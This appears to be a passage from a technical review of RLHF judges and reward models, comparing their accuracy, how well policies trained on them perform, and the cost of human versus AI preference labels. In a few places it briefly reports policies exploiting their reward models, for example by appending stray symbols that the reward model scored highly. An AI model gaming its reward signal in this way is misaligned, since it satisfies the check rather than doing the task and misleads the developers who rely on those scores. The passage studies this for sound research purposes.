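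There are simpler explanations too. The final graders were reward models with accuracies of 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%, within a point of the best ones used in training. They were wrong on between a fifth and a third of test cases, so they are a poor basis for deciding that a 70% accurate reward model produces a worse policy than a 60% accurate one. The researchers also picked the best policy from many combinations of reward model and training length. If most of the saved reward models had intermediate accuracy, one of them would probably produce the best result by chance.

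The paradox also has little to do with the size of the reward model. The researchers used the same architecture throughout and varied accuracy by stopping training early, and they list the model's size among the things they did not study.

### Later tests of the paradox

Razin and colleagues tested the idea with a cleaner design. They treated a strong reward model as the true standard and trained five reward models on its labels, using different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from other models. They added a sixth that ranked every pair correctly but gave scores that were close together. They then used each reward model to train a 2.8-billion-parameter policy in three runs.

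The sixth model improved the policy's true score significantly more slowly than the less accurate models, which were 59% to 66% accurate on the policy's own answers. After the first pass through the data, the gain in true score had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of the rewards and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation is due in large part to the artificial sixth model, and none of these correlations is precise because there were so few reward models.

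The advantage of the less accurate reward models did not last. With longer training, the true scores of policies trained with them levelled off sooner and could start to fall. A short experiment can therefore favour a mediocre judge that would do worse in a longer one. At the same true score, policies trained with accurate reward models had also moved less from their starting point. Razin and colleagues expect accurate models to be harder to exploit, and point out that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice when a developer only uses it to pick the best of several answers.

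Among good reward models, accuracy on a standard benchmark predicts very little about how well the trained policy scores. Malik and colleagues trained policies against eight strong reward models whose RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 55.5 to 68.5. After PPO, the policies scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the best one was trained against the reward model with the lowest benchmark score. The correlation between benchmark score and policy score was about −0.2, which is indistinguishable from zero with only eight points.

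*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports that, across several policies, accuracy on RewardBench 2 was negatively correlated with the policy's gain, and choosing a reward model by accuracy often meant choosing the wrong one. Similar trends held with a different dataset, a different gold model and a GPT model as the evaluator, so one faulty grader is unlikely to be the cause.

For judges that write out their reasoning, *R-Align* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.37 between a judge's accuracy on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, and the quality of the policy trained with it. A score that also took the judges' reasons into account reached 0.95, but the paper introduces a training method built around such reasons, so others need to check that result. The 0.37 correlation is low partly because the judges' accuracies ranged only from 73% to 76%, which left little for accuracy to predict,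 whereas Google's judges were 15 points apart.

The newer results support the claim that accuracy is a poor guide for choosing between reward models of similar quality, but they don't support the broader paradox, in which moderate accuracy is an advantage.

### Evaluations too blunt to show a difference

Another possible explanation is that small judges do make policies worse, but the experiments are too small to detect it. When Lee and colleagues at Google compared 71% with 68%, the p-value was 0.07, about what 1,500 independent ratings of each policy would produce. Detecting a true three-point gap 80% of the time would take about 3,700 ratings of each policy. The researchers collected ratings on roughly 2,000 sets of answers across all their experiments. Three people rated each set, and three ratings of the same summary give less information than ratings of three different summaries.

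Comparing the two policies directly would have required less data. If one beats the other 54% of the time, as their win rates over SFT suggest, about 1,200 independent comparisons would detect the difference four times out of five.

Google's procedure may also have hidden some of the damage. From each training run, the researchers chose four versions of the policy with high rewards, asked a general language model how often each beat the SFT model, read a dozen examples and kept the best version. If the small judge's reward model made the policy worse late in training, this step could have replaced the damaged version with an earlier one. The general language model acted as a second judge, which would also have helped the policy whose own judge was weaker. Such checks are sensible for a developer, but they make it harder to measure the first judge's effect. Before people saw the summaries,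 the researchers also removed stray symbols from the ends, which they suspected the policies had added to exploit the reward model.

Differences in response length can hide a gap between policies or create one. In Google's study, correcting for length removed the gap between the two judges' policies but not the gap between two ways of training with the smallest judge. After the correction, the policy that this judge scored directly still had a win rate of 65%, six points higher than the policy trained through a reward model on the same judge's labels. The evaluation could therefore detect a difference of about six points, but it could easily have missed a difference of two or three points between judge sizes.

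When a model grades the policies, its random errors shrink the measured difference between them, just as a judge's random errors dilute its labels. A grader that errs on 30% of comparisons makes a true win rate of 60% look like 54%. The grader's consistent biases are worse, because testing on more prompts does not remove them. If the grader and the small judge both favor long answers, the policy trained on the small judge's labels can look as good as the large judge's policy, or better.

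Part of the gap in label accuracy may come from how accuracy is measured. For helpful dialogue, Google's reward model trained on human labels matched 76.0% of held-out human choices, and the one trained on the large judge's labels matched 67.8%. The policies trained with these two reward models did about equally well with evaluators. The first reward model had learned from the same pool of annotators who supplied the test labels, so some of its eight-point lead probably comes from learning their habits, which doesn't necessarily lead to better answers.

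Insensitive evaluation cannot fully explain the small gaps, because some experiments have found large differences. Gao and colleagues saw policies deteriorate sharply at high error rates when the grader was the gold model that defined the correct labels. Guo and colleagues found a wide gap between policies trained with different PaLM 2 judges, which compared the policy's answers during training, even though the grader was imperfect.

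## What a preference label costs and when a larger judge pays

Whether a larger judge is worth using depends on its price and on the quality of the policy trained on its labels. Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a label from a large model cost less than a tenth as much as one from a person. Repeating their calculation at newer prices gives very different estimates for a frontier model and a small open one.

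### The 2023 estimate at newer prices

Lee and colleagues labelled with PaLM 2 but used the list price of GPT-4, then \$0.03 per 1,000 input tokens and \$0.06 per 1,000 output tokens. For Reddit summaries, the prompt averaged 830 tokens and the judge's explanation 61. The judge saw each pair in both orders, so one label cost, in dollars,

$$2\times(830\times 0.00003+61\times 0.00006)\approx 0.057$$

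The human price is based on Google Cloud's annotation service, which charged \$90 to \$129 per 1,000 units of 50 words. A post with its two summaries averaged 304 words, so a human label came to \$0.67, about 12 times the price of a label from the model. At these rates, labeling the dataset's 92,000 pairs would cost about \$5,300 with the model and \$62,000 with people.

The estimate seems to omit the judge's second reading of the prompt. After writing its explanation, the judge read the whole prompt again with the explanation attached before giving its probabilities for "1" and "2". Including that reading raises the price to about \$0.11, so a human label costs six times as much instead of 12 times. A judge that ends its explanation with a written verdict needs only one call per order, and the prices below assume this procedure.

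*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) gives newer prices, using the July 2026 rates of Groq, which hosts open models. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), which compared people and models at marking opinions in text, also gives newer prices, with a list price for GPT-5.2 Pro and a range for models that researchers run themselves. The prices of \$4 and \$20 only illustrate what a frontier model might cost.

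| Judge | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | One label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | \$30 | \$60 | \$0.057 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | \$21 | \$168 | \$0.055 |
| Frontier model, illustrative price | \$4 | \$20 | \$0.0091 |
| Qwen3-32B, hosted | \$0.29 | \$0.59 | \$0.00055 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hosted | \$0.05 | \$0.08 | \$0.00009 |
| Small open model, self-hosted | \$0.05–0.25 | \$0.05–0.25 | \$0.00009–0.00045 |

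At the illustrative price, a frontier label costs about a sixth of the 2023 estimate, but about 100 times as much as a label from the hosted 8-billion-parameter model. GPT-5.2 Pro costs almost as much per label as GPT-4 did, so a developer who always buys the most expensive model may have saved almost nothing.

The self-hosted price assumes a busy GPU. If we also assume that a GPU rents for \$2 an hour, it has to process about 2,200 tokens a second to reach \$0.25 per million and 11,000 a second to reach \$0.05. If the GPU is idle half the time, each label costs twice as much.

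### Hidden reasoning tokens

Providers typically charge for a model's reasoning tokens at the output price, even when the customer cannot see them. Liu and colleagues measured 43, 200 and 982 reasoning tokens per verdict at low, medium and high effort. At \$20 per million output tokens, this reasoning would raise the price of a frontier label from \$0.009 to \$0.011, \$0.017 and \$0.048, respectively. At high effort, a GPT-5.2 Pro label would cost about \$0.39, more than half of Google's price for a human label.

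An 8-billion-parameter judge that reasons and writes 982 tokens per verdict still costs only about \$0.00025 a label at the hosted price, a thirty-sixth of the price of a frontier judge that doesn't reason. Long reasoning is therefore an inexpensive way to improve a small judge, provided the judge can reason well enough to benefit.

Banerjee and colleagues counted the tokens used by their judge, Qwen3-32B. It voted 32 times on each of 105,882 pairs of dialogue answers, which cost \$1,053. The judge wrote about 390 tokens per vote, far more than a bare ranking needs, and this output accounted for about three-quarters of the cost. On summaries it wrote about 680 tokens per vote, and the total cost doubled.

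Most of those votes were probably unnecessary. On average, 91.9% of the votes on a dialogue pair matched the majority. Lee and colleagues also found that averaging 16 sampled explanations made their judge agree with people less often. Two votes per pair, one in each order, would have cut the dialogue bill to about \$66.

### What people charge

Dataset papers report prices for human labels that differ by more than a factor of ten. Liu and colleagues, the separate team that trained the Skywork reward models, estimate \$0.10 to \$0.70 per preference pair. Fewer than 20 trained annotators spent between 10 seconds and 5 minutes on each pair. They produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, which implies roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. The hosted Qwen judge labeled a similar number of pairs for about \$1,000.

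Banerjee and colleagues use \$1.30 per human label, a figure they derive from Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming project, in which crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into harmful answers. The crowdworkers cost at least \$60,000 for about 39,000 to 45,000 samples. Holding a conversation takes longer than comparing two finished answers, so the figure may be too high for the labels alone.

Unusable work raises the price further. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) paid crowdworkers a nominal \$0.41 per example to decide whether "they" referred to one person or several. The researchers had to discard the work of 23 of the 41 workers but still paid them, so each usable example cost \$0.93. Local students cost \$0.69 per example and were more accurate. The task differs from preference labelling, but inattentive annotators are a risk in both.

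Expert labels cost even more. Assuming a specialist earns \$100 an hour and spends five minutes on a pair, each label costs \$8.33, about 900 times as much as the illustrative frontier label. Expert labels may still be the right comparison for medical or legal answers, since a crowdworker could not tell which answer is correct.

AI labels are not always cheaper than crowd labels. In the sentiment study, having three crowdworkers annotate an example cost £0.41, or about £0.14 per judgment. By the study's estimate, which assumes about 10,000 tokens per example, GPT-5.2 Pro would cost \$0.36 per example, well above the price of one crowdworker's judgment.

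### Answers, training labels and validation

Generating the answers that the judge compares also costs money. Banerjee and colleagues paid \$15.56, or about \$0.00015 per pair, to have an 8-billion-parameter model write the conversations and both final answers. That was under 2% of their bill, but it would have been about a fifth with only two votes per pair. A frontier model would be much more expensive. At the illustrative price, two 200-token answers to a 300-token prompt cost \$0.0104, slightly more than the frontier label that compares them.

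A small judge must be trained on human labels before it can label anything itself. Afzali and colleagues used 30% of the 70,781 HH-RLHF pairs left after filtering, or about 21,200 labels, which would cost about \$14,200 at \$0.67 each. Training the judge took about 40 minutes, which adds a few dollars at most on a small machine.

The judge then labelled the other 49,500 pairs almost for free, but spreading the cost of the human labels over those pairs adds \$0.29 per label. The illustrative frontier model could have labelled the same pairs for about \$450. If a developer has to buy the human labels, the small judge becomes cheaper only after about 1.6 million labels, or about 460,000 if the developer buys just the 6,250 human labels that were enough in Tao and Li's experiment.

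A small trained judge is cheaper than a frontier model and may also predict users' choices better, as the advertising study found. A developer who already has suitable human labels also avoids most of the cost. Afzali and colleagues trained a policy using the confidence weighting described earlier and human labels for only 20% of the dataset. It scored 70.3%, compared with 69.7% for a policy trained on the full human set, though a difference that small could be chance.

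Any judge needs checking against human labels on the task at hand. Measuring agreement near 75% to within three points either way takes about 800 human-labelled pairs, which cost \$536 at Google's price. For the same money, the illustrative frontier judge could label 59,000 pairs. Banerjee and colleagues checked the model that graded their policies on 50 comparisons per task, which gives a margin of error of about 12 points either way.

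People may also have to evaluate the finished policy. Even if a ranking cost no more than a human preference label, the roughly 6,000 rankings that Lee and colleagues collected would cost \$4,000, compared with an estimated \$5,300 for the AI labels. A study that compares four judges and has people evaluate every policy can spend more on evaluation than on labels.

### The price of online judging

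The longest online runs by Guo and colleagues took roughly three million judge calls, with no written explanations. At the prices above and with Reddit-length prompts, such a run costs about \$10,300 with the frontier model, \$740 with Qwen3-32B and \$130 with the 8-billion-parameter model. Labelling a fixed set of 92,000 pairs the same way with the frontier model costs about \$600.

In the study of reasoning judges, compute for the online judge comes to about \$7,700 at \$2 per GPU-hour. Training a reasoning judge took another 800 to 1,500 GPU-hours, or \$1,600 to \$3,000, before policy training began. Training a judge that gave only a score took 80 to 160 GPU-hours.

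A small judge trained on a fixed dataset may also need new human labels before it can be used in online training. Afzali and colleagues used their 0.5-billion-parameter judge to label new answers from a 3-billion-parameter policy. The resulting policy beat its supervised fine-tuned version on 56.3% of dialogue prompts and 44.1% of summaries. With a separate reward model of the same size, the figures were 85.3% and 66.9%.

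The researchers attribute the failure to training their judge on the original dataset's answers, which differed from the policy's own. The judge's size can't explain the failure, because both judges had half a billion parameters. A developer could retrain the judge on the policy's recent answers, but each round would require more human labels at \$0.10 to \$1.30 apiece.

### Human and AI labels at equal budgets

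Most studies compare equal numbers of human and AI labels, which favors human labels because they cost far more. Banerjee and colleagues gave both sources the same budget. They trained three policies of 7 or 8 billion parameters with SFT and DPO, spending \$100 to \$1,000 on each dataset. They also tested a \$13,000 budget for human data. An AI-labelled pair of dialogue answers cost \$0.0102 in total, so \$1,000 bought about 98,000 of them, compared with 769 human-labelled pairs. An open model, gpt-oss-20b, then compared each policy's answers with reference answers.

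On both tasks, most of the improvement from AI-labelled data came within the first few hundred dollars of spending. On dialogue, human labels became competitive only at the \$13,000 tier, where they beat the best AI-labelled result for two of the three policies. On summaries, human labels never matched AI labels. The Llama policy's best win rate was 72% with AI-labelled data and 59% with 10,000 human-labelled pairs.

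Training on a small human dataset could make a policy worse. The Qwen policy won 41% of summary comparisons before training, 20% after training on 230 human pairs and 53% after training on 12,000. At a total cost of \$13,000, nearly every mix of human and AI labels did worse than the better of the two alone.

The experiment compares whole datasets, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. The AI-labelled pairs contained answers from a modern assistant model, whereas the human-labelled summaries came from much older models, and every policy learned from the winning answers before DPO. The evaluator was also a language model and may favor the same kinds of answers as the AI judge.

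The conclusion on dialogue also depends on the price of human labels. Banerjee and colleagues' findings held at every price they tested, from \$1.00 to \$1.60. If human-labeled pairs cost \$0.10 each, the low end of the Skywork estimate, the 10,000 pairs would cost \$1,000, the same as the largest AI budget. Human labels would then do better on dialogue for two of the three policies.

The gains from AI labels level off as the budget grows, which is the most useful result for choosing a judge. The Olmo policy's dialogue win rate even fell from 88% to 79% at the highest AI budget, while the share of its answers that stopped in mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. The researchers think data quality sets the ceiling, because one small model wrote every answer and one judge labelled them all. If so, a developer who has reached the ceiling should spend any more money on better answers or a better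 judge, though the study tested neither.

### Cost and policy quality across the experiments

The table lists prices alongside results from earlier sections. The policy results were measured, but most of the costs are estimates. Scores can be compared only within a study.

| Study and measure | Judge | Cost per label | Basis of the cost | Policy result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, summaries, win rate over SFT | People | \$0.67 | Estimated from a 2023 price list | 73% |
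| | PaLM 2 L | \$0.009 | Estimated, illustrative frontier price | 71% |
| | PaLM 2 XS | \$0.0001 | Estimated, hosted 8B price | 68% |
| Guo and colleagues, online, win rate over SFT | PaLM 2 L | \$0.007 | Estimated, illustrative frontier price | 95.2% |
| | PaLM 2 XS | \$0.0001 | Estimated, hosted 8B price | 82.3% |
| Tao and Li, dialogue, gold reward | People | \$0.67 | Estimated | 4.63 |
| | GPT-4 | \$0.057 | Estimated, 2023 price | 4.52 |
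| | OPT-125M | \$0.67 | Estimated, one purchased human label per AI label | 4.84 |
| Afzali and colleagues, dialogue, gold reward accuracy | People | \$0.67 | Estimated | 71.1% |
| | Qwen2.5-0.5B | \$0.29 | Estimated, with purchased training labels | 72.0% |
| Geng and colleagues, average of 11 benchmarks | GPT-4o | \$0.037 | Reported bill of about \$10,000 | 63.0 |
| | Model-size rule | None | No judge | 63.4 |
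| Banerjee and colleagues, summaries, win rate over reference | People | \$1.30 | Estimated | 59% |
| | Qwen3-32B | \$0.019 | Measured tokens at list prices, answers included | 72% |

In the two Google experiments, the value of a larger judge depends on how it is used. Labeling a fixed dataset of 92,000 pairs with the larger judge would cost about \$830 more and raise the win rate by three points, a gain that may be due to chance. Using it in an online run of three million calls would cost about \$10,100 more and raise the win rate by almost 13 points. Each point costs more in the online run, but the gain is much more likely to be real.

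OPT-125M is the cheapest judge to run, but its total cost is among the highest in the table because Tao and Li's main experiment used one human label for every label the judge produced. A smaller training set also worked and would cut the cost to about \$0.04. In the Tülu 3 experiment, policies trained with GPT-4-class judges scored within 0.7 points of one another, a difference too uncertain to justify paying even slightly more for one of those judges.

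### When many cheap labels beat fewer expensive ones

By the earlier calculation, PaLM 2 XS would need about 4.9 times as many labels as PaLM 2 L if its mistakes were random. Let $s$ and $l$ be the price of a label from the small and the large judge, and $g$ everything else that each additional pair costs. The small judge is cheaper when

$$4.9\,(g+s) < g+l, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad g < \frac{l-4.9\,s}{3.9}$$

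The limit is \$0.0022 per pair when the small judge is the hosted 8-billion-parameter model and the large judge is the illustrative frontier model. The table compares 1,000 labels from the large judge with 4,900 from the small one in four cases. It puts the cost of training at about \$0.001 per pair, assuming \$2 per GPU-hour and the 80 GPU-hours that one pass through 164,000 examples took in the study of reasoning judges.

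| Other costs of each pair | $g$ | 4,900 small-judge labels | 1,000 large-judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| An 8B model writes the answers | \$0.00015 | \$1.20 | \$9.20 |
| The same, with one training pass | \$0.0011 | \$6.00 | \$10.20 |
| The same, with two training passes | \$0.0021 | \$10.70 | \$11.20 |
| A frontier model writes the answers | \$0.0104 | \$51.40 | \$19.50 |

When a small model writes the answers and training costs are left out, the large judge costs almost eight times as much as the small one. Including the cost of two training passes removes nearly all of the small judge's advantage, and when a frontier model writes the answers, the large judge is much cheaper. High-effort reasoning would raise the large judge's cost in the frontier-model case to about \$59, making the small judge slightly cheaper. But a judge that reasons for longer is probably more accurate, so the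 small judge would need more than 4.9 times as many labels to match it.

The difference in cost between the judges is often too small to matter. With small-model answers and one training pass, the 5,000 labels that were almost enough for Lee and colleagues' reward model cost about \$51 from the large judge, while 24,500 labels from the small judge cost about \$30. The saving would pay for about 30 human labels. For a million large-judge labels, the same switch would save about \$4,200, which is enough to influence the choice of judge.

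The factor is lower for trained judges of similar quality. By the same calculation, the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge that Afzali and colleagues trained would need only about 1.6 times as many labels as the 7-billion-parameter one. If running costs are proportional to size, the larger judge is cheaper once each additional pair costs more than \$0.00014, roughly what it cost Banerjee and colleagues to have an 8-billion-parameter model write one. Any training cost further favors the larger judge.

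All of these calculations assume that the small judge's errors are random and that the developer can always find new prompts. The first assumption did not hold for Google's smallest judge, whose reward model still lagged despite ample labels. Liu and colleagues saw something similar at a much larger scale with their Skywork reward models, where adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs to a smaller curated set hardly improved the reward model. Careful curation did help, and it included human checks on fewer than 500,000 pairs, a couple of percent of the final pool. Where a small judge repeats the same mistake, there is no break-even point, and a larger judge or some human correction is the only way to get better labels.
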